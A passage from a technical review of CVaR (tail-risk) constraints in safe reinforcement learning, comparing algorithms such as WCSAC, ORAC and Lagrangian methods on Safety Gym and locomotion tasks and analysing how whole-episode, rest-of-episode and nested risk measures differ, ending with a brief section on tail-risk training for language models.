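Yang and colleagues (2021) tested the Gaussian version of WCSAC on StaticEnv, a simple navigation task in which a robot starts at a random position and has to reach a fixed goal near a hazardous area. Each step inside that area adds a cost of 1, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 15. They trained WCSAC at tail levels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For comparison, they trained soft actor-critic (SAC) without a constraint, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier on mean cost (SAC-Lagrangian), and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a trust-region method that also limits the mean. They trained each method with three random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes, so every row below pools 300 episodes.

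| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, alpha = 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, alpha = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, alpha = 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

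Each version of WCSAC met the limit of 15 at the tail level it was trained for, and the versions trained at alpha = 0.9 and 0.5 were well below it, with CVaRs of 4.6 and 3.6. At alpha = 0.1, however, those two versions had CVaRs of 31.4 and 17.9. Only the version trained at 0.1 met the limit there, with a CVaR of 14.3. It stayed well away from the hazard and still reached the goal, but it earned the lowest return of the six. A random policy scored −20.1.

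Most of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. For the version trained at 0.5, that tenth contributed 0.1 × 17.9 = 1.79 to a mean of 1.8. For the version trained at 0.1, it contributed 1.43 to a mean that rounds to 1.4. Because the other nine tenths of episodes cost almost nothing in both cases, these policies come close to the general bound that CVaR at 0.1 is at most five times CVaR at 0.5. The version trained at 0.5 had a CVaR of 3.6 at 0.5, which allows at most 18.0 at 0.1, and the measured value was 17.9. Cost was less concentrated in the version trained at 0.9, where the worst tenth contributed about three quarters of it.

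At alpha = 0.01, the same bound allows a CVaR of 179 for the version trained at 0.5 and 143 for the version trained at 0.1. The version trained at 0.1 spent about 430 steps in the hazard over its 300 test episodes, almost all of them in 30 episodes. Its CVaR at 0.01 is about 14 if the steps were spread evenly over those 30 episodes, and 143 if they all fell in three. Yang and colleagues don't report this figure, and their test could not have estimated it precisely, because the worst 1% of 300 episodes is three episodes. Pooling also hides differences between seeds. If one of the three policies incurred all 430 steps in ten of its episodes, its own CVaR at 0.1 was 43.

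Extrapolating from the milder episodes requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted both a normal and a generalised Pareto distribution to costs sampled from their environment, and the Pareto distribution followed the tail more closely. They also warn that extreme samples are so scarce that single values can dominate the fit.

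SAC-Lagrangian has the most worrying result. Its mean cost of 14.3 is within the limit, but its worst tenth averages 141.8, more than nine times the limit and two and a half times the figure for unconstrained SAC. CPO had a similar mean and a much smaller tail. Each method had only three seeds, so one bad policy could be responsible for SAC-Lagrangian's large tail. A robot that gets stuck in the hazard for hundreds of steps would produce such numbers, and Yang and colleagues saw agents get stuck this way early in training.

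### Five algorithms that limit the mean

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of several standard algorithms with the same protocol. They took the final policy from each training run, switched off its random choice of actions and ran it for 100 new episodes of up to 1,000 steps, each with a new layout. The limit is 25. They computed the CVaR at alpha = 0.1 for each run, then averaged over runs.

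The five algorithms all limit mean cost. Three add a Lagrange multiplier to a standard method (SAC, PPO, or the older trust-region method TRPO). The other two are CPO and FOCOPS. FOCOPS solves a constrained trust-region problem and then projects the solution back onto the neural network. In the tasks, a simple robot has to reach a series of goals (PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2) or press a series of buttons (PointButton1).

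| Task | Algorithm | CVaR at 0.1 | Multiple of limit | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
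| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

The tail costs range from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. But only CPO also met the limit on mean cost, so most rows aren't examples of policies that are safe on average and unsafe in the tail. For example, FOCOPS on PointGoal1 would still have a mean cost of about 43 without its worst tenth of episodes. CPO fits the pattern better, since its mean cost would be about 6 without its worst tenth. But it barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with 25 for three other methods.

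The largest figure in the table, 18.2, comes from a single training run.

### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

A constraint on the mean may be too weak. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger kinds of constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, with one seed per configuration.

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts the worst violation still to come, giving less weight to distant ones. In some configurations, the policy pursues reward only in states that the critic considers safe, and elsewhere just tries to reduce the predicted violation.
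- **Budget as state (4 runs).** As in an earlier method, Sauté RL, the robot observes what fraction of its cost budget is left. Once the budget runs out, a penalty replaces the reward.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The critic still predicts only mean cost, but λ responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes. One version uses their CVaR at 0.1, which with ten episodes is the cost of the single worst one. Another uses the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
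- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** As in SL-SAC, a quantile critic supplies the policy's penalty, and the multiplier follows the measured CVaR of recent episodes.

None of the policies brought the tail within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested 17 of the PointGoal1 policies, including one without a constraint, over the full 100 episodes. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only those with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over the limit. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero at every setting, and the CVaR was between 200 and 420.

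A robot that gets no return and still has episodes with costs in the hundreds is not being cautious. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go for its task, so penalizing cost also discourages useful movement. That would explain the lost return, but not why the high-cost tail remains. The robots may have been stuck in hazards again. In a separate record of cumulative cost, the worst navigation episodes accumulated violations over much of the run.

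### Locomotion

The same measurements on four locomotion tasks with speed limits gave very different results. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own method, OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), which they adapted from the ORAC algorithm. It has three cost critics that each predict 16 quantiles, and it penalises the average of the top four, which corresponds to alpha = 0.25. While collecting data, it shifts each action towards higher predicted reward and lower predicted cost, using optimistic estimates when the predictions are uncertain.

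OQ-SAC penalizes tail cost with a fixed weight λ, which Tetteh and Fleming set for each task. It ranges from 20 to 30 for locomotion and from 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards are much smaller. Training therefore doesn't use the limit of 25, which applies only at the final test. They chose a fixed λ after an adaptive one ended with a return of −628 on the Ant task in a single run.

The table gives average return, then CVaR at alpha = 0.1.

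| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |

Each figure is an average over three seeds, except for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, which has five. OQ-SAC met the limit on every seed for HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and on four of five for Walker2d, where the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian met it on every seed for Ant and Walker2d, although it constrains only the mean. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe seed on every task, including Ant and Hopper, where its average CVaR is below the limit of 25. On HalfCheetah its mean cost was 548, close to its CVaR of 581, so it was speeding in almost every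 episode and its worst episodes were only slightly worse than average.

WCSAC was safe on every seed for HalfCheetah and Ant, but it earned a negative return on Ant. The comparison with OQ-SAC is a little unfair to WCSAC, because Tetteh and Fleming replaced its adaptive multiplier with a fixed λ of 5, while OQ-SAC used a λ chosen for each task.

The ablations of OQ-SAC suggest that the CVaR penalty may not have been needed. One variant penalised the mean of all 16 quantiles instead of the top four. Another kept the CVaR penalty but dropped the shift in actions. Both met the tail limit on every seed for HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper both also had higher returns than the full method (1,246 and 1,162 against 877), though with three seeds the differences are within the noise. No variant removed both the CVaR penalty and the shift in actions.

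Tetteh and Fleming also trained the two Lagrangian baselines with a stricter limit on the mean, either 10 or 5, and tested them against the tail limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian met the tail limit on HalfCheetah with a mean limit of 10, and on Hopper with a mean limit of 5. PPO-Lagrangian met it on Hopper, but not on HalfCheetah with either limit. Guaranteeing a CVaR of 25 at alpha = 0.1 would require a mean limit of 2.5, so a designer could use a looser limit than that on these tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, SAC-Lagrangian earned much less reward than OQ-SAC, 1,693 compared with 2,868. Each result comes from a single run.

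On four navigation tasks, none of OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian met the tail limit. Average return never rose above 7.0, and the CVaR ranged from 76 to 475. PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box to a goal, has the clearest cases of an acceptable mean with a bad tail. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, and OQ-SAC had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Almost all the cost was in the worst tenth, as on StaticEnv. (Tetteh and Fleming give the ratio for OQ-SAC as 10.2. With non-negative costs it cannot exceed 10, so the excess must come from rounding the mean.)

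### Episodes that are both safe and productive

Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast by how often an episode is both safe and high in return. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, and the median return of those safe episodes was above 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

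This is a useful diagnostic, but part of it follows from the definitions. If the ten worst of 100 episodes average 25 or less, at most nine can exceed 25, so a tail-safe policy must have at least 91 safe episodes. If it also keeps its return, most of that return must come from those episodes. It is still unclear why training produced such policies for running robots but not for navigating ones.

To look for a cause, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. They trained OQ-SAC once for each number, with the same seed and λ = 0.06 throughout.

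| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return in safe episodes | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, return barely changed, but safe episodes became rarer and the tail grew. Even with eight hazards, safe episodes earned as much return as unsafe ones, but only a third of episodes were safe. The run with two hazards did not follow this pattern. It ranked first by share of safe episodes but earned almost no return, and its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.2.

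The policy was not tail-safe with any number of hazards, perhaps partly because λ stayed at 0.06. The policy with one hazard was not far from the limit, and a larger penalty on cost might have brought it under. Tetteh and Fleming accept that one seed cannot establish a trend. They also accept that their study confounds the kind of task with the shape of the cost distribution, because the tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task.

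### ORAC: navigation with a controlled tail

Other results suggest that progress on the navigation tasks is possible. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORAC, the algorithm behind OQ-SAC. ORAC trains the policy as WCSAC does but changes how the robot explores. A risk-averse agent may avoid anything whose danger its critic overestimates, and so never collect the data that would correct the error. ORAC therefore collects data with a second policy, based on the highest reward and lowest tail cost that are plausible given how much an ensemble of critics disagrees.

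McCarthy and colleagues first tested this on a version of the guarded maze that Greenberg and colleagues had used. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. With a limit of 5 and alpha = 0.05, only the long path is acceptable. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, WCSAC learned the long path in six of ten training runs and ORAC in all ten. When the guard appeared in 10%, WCSAC learned it in three runs and ORAC in eight. In the failures they describe, WCSAC took neither path and never reached the goal.

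They then trained both methods on shortened versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400 steps per episode and a limit of 10. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed.

| Method | PointGoal1: return | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 | PointButton1: return | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
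| WCSAC, alpha = 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, alpha = 0.5 | 34.2 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, alpha = 0.25 | 32.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, alpha = 0.25 | 32.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

Every policy trained at alpha = 0.5 exceeded the limit at alpha = 0.25, as expected from the StaticEnv results, but by much less than the bound allows. WCSAC on PointGoal1 had a CVaR of 8.7 at 0.5, so its CVaR at 0.25 could have been at most 17.4, and it was 11.9. Cost was spread over many episodes here rather than concentrated in a few. The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are small. On PointButton1 at alpha = 0.5, ORAC met the limit and WCSAC did not (9.6 ± 3.5 against 11.9 ± 2.8), but if the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, many individual ORAC policies also exceeded the limit.

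On PointGoal1, McCarthy and colleagues found that ORAC cut the tail to the limit at alpha = 0.25 and kept over 90% of SAC-Lagrangian's return. Their limit of 10 in 400 steps is proportionally the same as Tetteh and Fleming's 25 in 1,000. They didn't measure the CVaR at alpha = 0.1, but it could be anywhere from 10 to 25, at most 2.5 times the limit. The lowest figure that Tetteh and Fleming found on PointGoal1 with eight or more hazards was 4.4 times the limit. However, McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps instead of one million, and lengthened the time that each step simulates. The stricter constraints may therefore have failed as much because of short training as because of the task itself.

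The results also depend on how CVaR is computed. The WCSAC rows above use a modified version that computes CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and a learned threshold. With the original quantile critic, CVaR at 0.5 over five seeds was 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1, both over the limit of 10, though return was slightly higher. In Yang and colleagues' later tests, however, the quantile version met its limit but lost much of its return.

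McCarthy and colleagues also tested tail levels down to alpha = 0.05 in CityLearn, a simulator of a building's energy use. The agent has to keep the indoor temperature comfortable during random power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid. The limit on temperature cost is 720 per month, or 1 per step.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.05 | Temperature violations during outages |
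|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 | 0.73 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 0.70 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 0.65 |

WCSAC and ORAC both met the limit but lost more than twice as much return. WCSAC lowered the CVaR by 161, mainly by lowering the mean by 149, so the gap between the two shrank by only 12. The building did only slightly better in the outages that cause bad months. When cost builds up at every step, an agent can satisfy a CVaR constraint by reducing cost on ordinary days.

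### The ceiling on every loss

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to measure progress on constrained reinforcement learning. The way it counts cost limits what any of these tests can show about extreme losses. By default, each step has a single indicator of whether anything unsafe happened, as *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) describes, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an episode's total cost can't exceed 1,000. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, introduced a successor with more robots and tasks. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, breaking two rules in the same step can add 2 to the cost, so the maximum is somewhat higher but still limited.

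With a limit of 25, the highest possible episode cost under the single indicator is 40 times the limit, so such a benchmark cannot contain Policy B, which loses 50,000 times the limit once in a million episodes. The ceiling also limits how much the measured CVaR can rise deeper in the tail. If a policy's worst tenth of episodes already averages 475, its CVaR at any deeper level can be at most about twice as high, however badly the robot behaves.

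Small test samples add to the problem. A CVaR limit of 25 at alpha = 0.1 permits an episode of maximum cost once in 400, and a test of 100 episodes would miss such an event 78% of the time. OQ-SAC incurred no cost on HalfCheetah in 100 episodes per policy, but a policy with a 3% chance of a disastrous episode would match that result about one time in 20. If the disaster cost 1,000, that policy's true CVaR at 0.1 would be 300. Nothing suggests that the OQ-SAC policies have such failures, but ruling out a rate of full-cost episodes above one in 400 with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 episodes without one.

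An indicator also doesn't measure how severe a violation is within a step. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, partly changes this with costs that grow as the robot rises above a height threshold or moves deeper into some hazards. Speeding, touching the ground with a forbidden limb and leaving the permitted area still have all-or-nothing costs. Even the graded costs have a physical limit, because a robot can only rise so high or go so deep into a hazard.

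## Does the limit apply to one step, the rest of an episode or the whole episode?

The tests in the previous section added up the cost of each episode and averaged the highest totals. Training methods often constrain the tail of a different cost, such as the cost of a single step or, in worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), the remaining cost from each state. Authors call all of these CVaR constraints, but a policy can meet one and exceed another's limit by a factor of ten.

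Suppose a robot has 1,000-step episodes, a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit of 25 and an alpha of 0.1. It reaches a patch of ice in one episode out of ten. Once on the ice, it has a 0.1 probability of sliding through a hazard for 250 steps, and otherwise crosses at no cost. Episodes without ice have no cost.

Across all episodes, 1% have a cost of 250. The average cost of the worst tenth is therefore 0.01 × 250/0.1 = 25, so the policy just meets the limit when it is measured from the start. Once the agent is on the ice, the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes is 250, which is above the limit.

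| The constraint limits the tail of | CVaR in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| the cost of a single step | 0.025 per step, or 25 per 1,000 steps | whether unsafe steps fall in one episode or in many |
| the remaining cost from each state | 25 at the start, 250 on the ice | the cost already incurred |
| the total cost, seen from the start | 25 | how bad the prospects are in states that few episodes reach |

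### A single step

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat every step as a separate outcome. They consider a step at a random time, where step t has probability (1 − γ)γ^t and γ is the discount factor, and limit the CVaR of what happens at that step. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, this CVaR is the average of

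> η + (c − η)⁺/α

at the best threshold η, where c is the cost of the step. With η fixed, the expression is just a modified cost for each step, which any standard algorithm can handle. Lee and colleagues run PPO on the modified signal and adjust η and the Lagrange multiplier between rounds. They prove that, for a fixed η, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimum as the constrained one if some policy meets the constraint with room to spare.

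When cost only records whether a step is unsafe, however, this constraint is equivalent to a limit on the mean. If a share p of steps is unsafe, and p is below α, the single-step CVaR is p/α, so limiting it also limits p and therefore the average (discounted) cost. In the example, p is 0.0025. A policy with two or three unsafe steps in every episode and a policy that is unsafe for all 1,000 steps of one episode in 400 can both have this p.

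The constraint captures more when the quantity varies in size. A constraint on speed limits the average speed over the fastest tenth of steps, so it depends on how far the robot exceeds a speed limit, whereas an indicator only records whether it does.

Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of task. With speed constraints, η settled at the matching quantile of the trained robot's speeds. On four navigation tasks with indicator costs, their policies incurred no cost, while unconstrained PPO incurred 38 to 207 per episode. Reward fell by about 35% to 90% on three of the tasks and rose on the fourth. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes, which is too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a quarter of all episodes are unsafe.

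### The rest of the episode

Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if the CVaR of its remaining cost is at most d at every step, so the policy of the robot on the ice does not count as safe.

If every episode starts in the same way, a policy that meets the rest-of-episode limit also meets the whole-episode limit. If starts are random, it may not. Suppose half of all layouts always produce a cost of 25, and the other half produce a cost of 250 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. The CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is 25 for each kind of layout, but about 36 when all episodes are pooled.

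WCSAC enforces the definition only on average across states, because it adjusts its multiplier λ using the average predicted CVaR over states in the replay buffer. In the example, the CVaR is 25 at the start. At the next stage it is 250 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest, which again averages 25, so the states at 250 don't cause λ to rise.

Averaging CVaR over starting states can also hide danger that is visible from the beginning. If one layout in ten always costs 250 and the others cost nothing, the whole-episode CVaR is 250, but the average is 25. The average is never higher than the whole-episode CVaR. Layouts in Safety Gym vary at random and the robots sense nearby hazards, so the difference could matter there. It can't have been decisive in the tests by Yang and colleagues, though, because the quantile version of WCSAC met its whole-episode limit at alpha = 0.5.

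Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the constraint should apply to starting states. They argue that one can treat every visited state as a new start when episodes are very long or discounting is strong, and that this works well in practice even when neither condition holds.

### What discounting changes

WCSAC trains on discounted cost, with a limit of about 2.5 instead of 25, but is tested on the full count of unsafe steps. At γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its size. A 250-step slide that begins at step 500 has a discounted cost of about 92 measured from the start of the slide, but about 0.6 measured from the start of the episode. Because 0.6 is below the limit of 2.5, a method that limited discounted cost only from the start of the episode would allow such a slide in every episode.

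Constraining the cost from later states as well reduces this problem, so Yang and colleagues expect the discounted limit to be approximately right even though cost doesn't build up evenly.

The arithmetic supports their claim for mean cost. If an unsafe step comes at least a few hundred steps into the episode, it adds 1 to the discounted cost at its own state, 0.99 at the state before, and so on, for a total of about 100. Twenty-five such steps add about 2,500 over 1,000 states, or 2.5 per state, regardless of when they occur after those first few hundred steps.

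No such identity holds for CVaR. Suppose one episode in ten contains the slide that begins at step 500. The whole-episode CVaR is 250, ten times the limit. If nothing reveals the slide in advance, the average discounted CVaR over visited states is about 10.6, four times the discounted limit. If the robot can tell from the first step that the slide is coming, the average is 2.5, and the policy appears to meet the constraint.

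### Why total cost has no ordinary recursion

Mean cost obeys a Bellman equation because the average cost from the start is the average of the averages one step later.

CVaR lacks this property. If the ice in the example always costs 250, the CVaR at alpha = 0.1 is still 250 on the ice and 0 off it, but the CVaR from the start rises from 25 to 250. No formula can therefore compute the CVaR from the start using only the two later values.

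The ranking of two plans can even reverse. Suppose the robot can cross the ice by a route that always costs 240 or by one that costs 250 with probability 0.1. The certain route has the lower CVaR when it is computed on the ice (240 against 250), but the risky route has the lower CVaR when it is computed from the start (25 against 240). A robot that reapplied the same criterion on reaching the ice would abandon the plan it had chosen at the start, which researchers call time inconsistency.

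A limit on total cost also gives less protection in states that the policy reaches less often. If a policy reaches a state in a fraction p of episodes, the worst α of those episodes make up a fraction pα of all episodes. With non-negative costs, their average total cost can therefore be as high as d/p. If d is 25, that is 250 for a state reached in one episode out of ten and 25,000 for a state reached in one out of a thousand.

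### Adding the running cost to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that one can reduce the problem of minimising the CVaR of total cost to an ordinary decision problem with a larger state. The extra variable keeps track of the accumulated cost, like the running budget in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. With b for the remaining budget, which starts at η, and c for the cost of a step, the undiscounted version is

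> V(s, b) = min over actions of E[ V(s′, b − c) ],

where V equals the overspending, (−b)⁺, when the episode ends. The lowest achievable CVaR is then the minimum over η of η + V(s₀, η)/α, where s₀ is the starting state.

The larger state also removes the conflict on the ice. The best η in the example is 0, so the robot arrives there with a budget of 0. The certain route exceeds that budget by 240 and the risky route by 25 on average, so the robot takes the risky route, as planned. It now minimises the same quantity at every step, the expected excess over a threshold fixed at the start.

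*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies the construction to other risk measures of total cost over a fixed number of steps. WCSAC's policy takes only the current state as input, without a budget, so it can't adapt to the cost already incurred in the episode.

### Adjusting the tail level

Chow and colleagues, in the work that interprets CVaR as robustness to modelling errors, track the tail level instead of the cost. They build on a result by Pflug and Pichler, which for the cost after the current step gives

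> CVaR_α = max over ξ of Σ P(s′)·ξ(s′)·CVaR_(α·ξ(s′)) from s′,

where ξ holds the weights that the adversary in that interpretation puts on the next states. The tail level at each next state changes by the same factor as its probability.

In the example, the adversary can give the ice a weight of 10, which raises both its probability and the tail level there from 0.1 to 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, and the mean cost from the ice is 25. The whole-episode limit offers so little protection on the ice because the episodes that reach it make up the entire worst tenth, and the constraint averages over all of them.

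Chow and colleagues claimed that an algorithm could find the best policy by choosing the best action at each state and tail level. Their method stored values on a grid of tail levels, interpolated between them and produced policies for all levels at once. Several later papers adopted it.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved this claim false in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, so the robustness interpretation still holds, but the decomposition can fail when the algorithm also chooses the policy. Their counterexample uses rewards and defines CVaR as the average of the worst half of outcomes. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it always receives 10. In the other, it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6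 and loses 50 with probability 0.4.

- If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes averages 0.
- If it gambles, the worst half consists of the losses of 50 (20% of all outcomes) and some of the payments of 10 (30%), for an average of −14.

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4. The error comes from letting the agent choose its action after seeing the adversary's weights. The certain option looks better when the weight on the choice state is low, and the gamble looks better when it is high. The adversary does best with a weight in between, which gives the agent a value of 4. A real policy has to commit to one action (or a fixed mixture) before the adversary chooses the weights that are worst for it. The two actions also tie at the adversary's best weights, so the algorithm might select the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

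A finer grid doesn't help, because interpolation doesn't cause the error. Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition works for VaR, and that their objection doesn't apply to methods that track accumulated reward or cost.

### Charging for overspending as it happens

Tracking the running cost is exact but hard to learn from, because the penalty arrives only when the episode ends. With discounting and no final step, Bäuerle and Ott's equation contains no cost term, and each update multiplies the next state's value by γ. Repeated updates therefore shrink any bounded initial guess to zero, as if no action ever had a cost. The true solution is unbounded in b, and the updates reach it only from a narrow class of starting functions.

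Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve both problems by charging for overspending at the step where it occurs. They work with rewards. In terms of cost, each step has a penalty of

> (c − b)⁺ − (−b)⁺.

A step that costs 8 has no penalty if the remaining budget is 20, a penalty of 3 if 5 is left, and the full penalty of 8 if the budget is used up. If the starting budget is zero or more, these penalties add up to the final overspending, so the best policy is the same as before. Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updates now converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point.

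Since the budget is continuous, they round it to a grid with spacing Δ. Rounding down and rounding up give a lower and an upper bound on the best CVaR. Each is within

> γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

of the true value. For step costs of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and 5,000 grid values between −100 and 100, the bound is about 40 at alpha = 0.1 and 400 at alpha = 0.01. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee means little at small alpha without a much finer grid. The actual error may be far smaller, and the gap between the two computed bounds shows a user how large it could be.

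They also give a version that learns from experience. The next budget depends only on the current budget and the observed reward, so one recorded step can update the values for every budget on the grid. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, this version converges with probability one to the values for the chosen grid.

Muni and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. A single training run gave policies for every alpha from 0.01 to 1. As alpha fell, the robot entered fewer craters and switched to a longer, safer route. At small alpha, both versions had a better CVaR than a policy trained for average reward. Their results were close except for alpha between 0.5 and 0.6, around the switch in routes.

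The experiments store values in tables rather than neural networks, and optimise the CVaR of a single reward without a separate constraint. In a constrained problem, one could multiply the same step penalties by λ/α and subtract them from the reward, but nobody has shown that this keeps the tail within a limit on robot tasks.

### Applying CVaR at every step

A nested risk measure has a simple recursion by construction. It applies CVaR to the immediate cost plus the risk of the next state:

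> N(s) = CVaR_α( c + N(s′) ).

In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruszczyński (2009) derived Bellman-style equations and solution methods for measures of this kind. The main argument for them is consistency over time. If one plan has the same immediate cost as another and is at least as safe from every state that may come next, it is also at least as safe now. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that only measures built by iterating static ones have this consistency. A static measure evaluates risk once, from the start, as the CVaR of total cost does.

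Consistency makes the measure very cautious. In the example, the nested value is 250 on the ice and also 250 at the start, ten times the static CVaR. Given the two routes across the ice, an agent using a nested measure always chooses the certain cost of 240 over a 10% chance of 250. Chow and colleagues attribute this caution to the adversary, which can now make the most harmful changes allowed at every step instead of spreading one budget of changes over the episode.

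Small risks also accumulate in a nested value. Suppose each step independently has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, at a cost of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the mean cost is 10 and the worst tenth of episodes averages about 16, well below 25. The nested value is the sum of the CVaR at each step, 0.1, which comes to 100, although an episode has almost no chance of costing that much. This illustrates the objection by Muni and colleagues that a nested value need not describe the tail of total outcomes and is harder to interpret.

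A nested limit at the start also doesn't guarantee the same limit later. If only one episode in a thousand reached the ice, the nested value at the start would be 0.001 × 250/0.1 = 2.5, although it would still be 250 on the ice. A designer who wants the limit to hold on the ice has to impose it there, as the definition by Yang and colleagues does. But if every way across the ice has a CVaR above 25, a policy qualifies only if it has no chance of reaching the ice.

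## What happens when language models are trained or filtered against tail risk?

For language models, each response to a prompt is an episode, and its cost is a harm or toxicity score from a second model. Researchers have trained language models on their worst-scoring responses, constrained the tail of the score relative to an earlier model, and filtered responses with a calibrated threshold. These methods mostly improved the scores they targeted. But the second model may score a catastrophic response only slightly worse than a rude one, and in that case limiting the tail of the score does little to limit severe harm.

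### A response as an episode

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the response is usually scored only once, at the end, so the cost of the last step is the cost of the whole episode. The next state is just the text so far plus the new token, so the only randomness comes from the prompt and the model's sampling. A bad tail can therefore come from a few prompts that nearly always produce harm or from rare bad samples on ordinary prompts.

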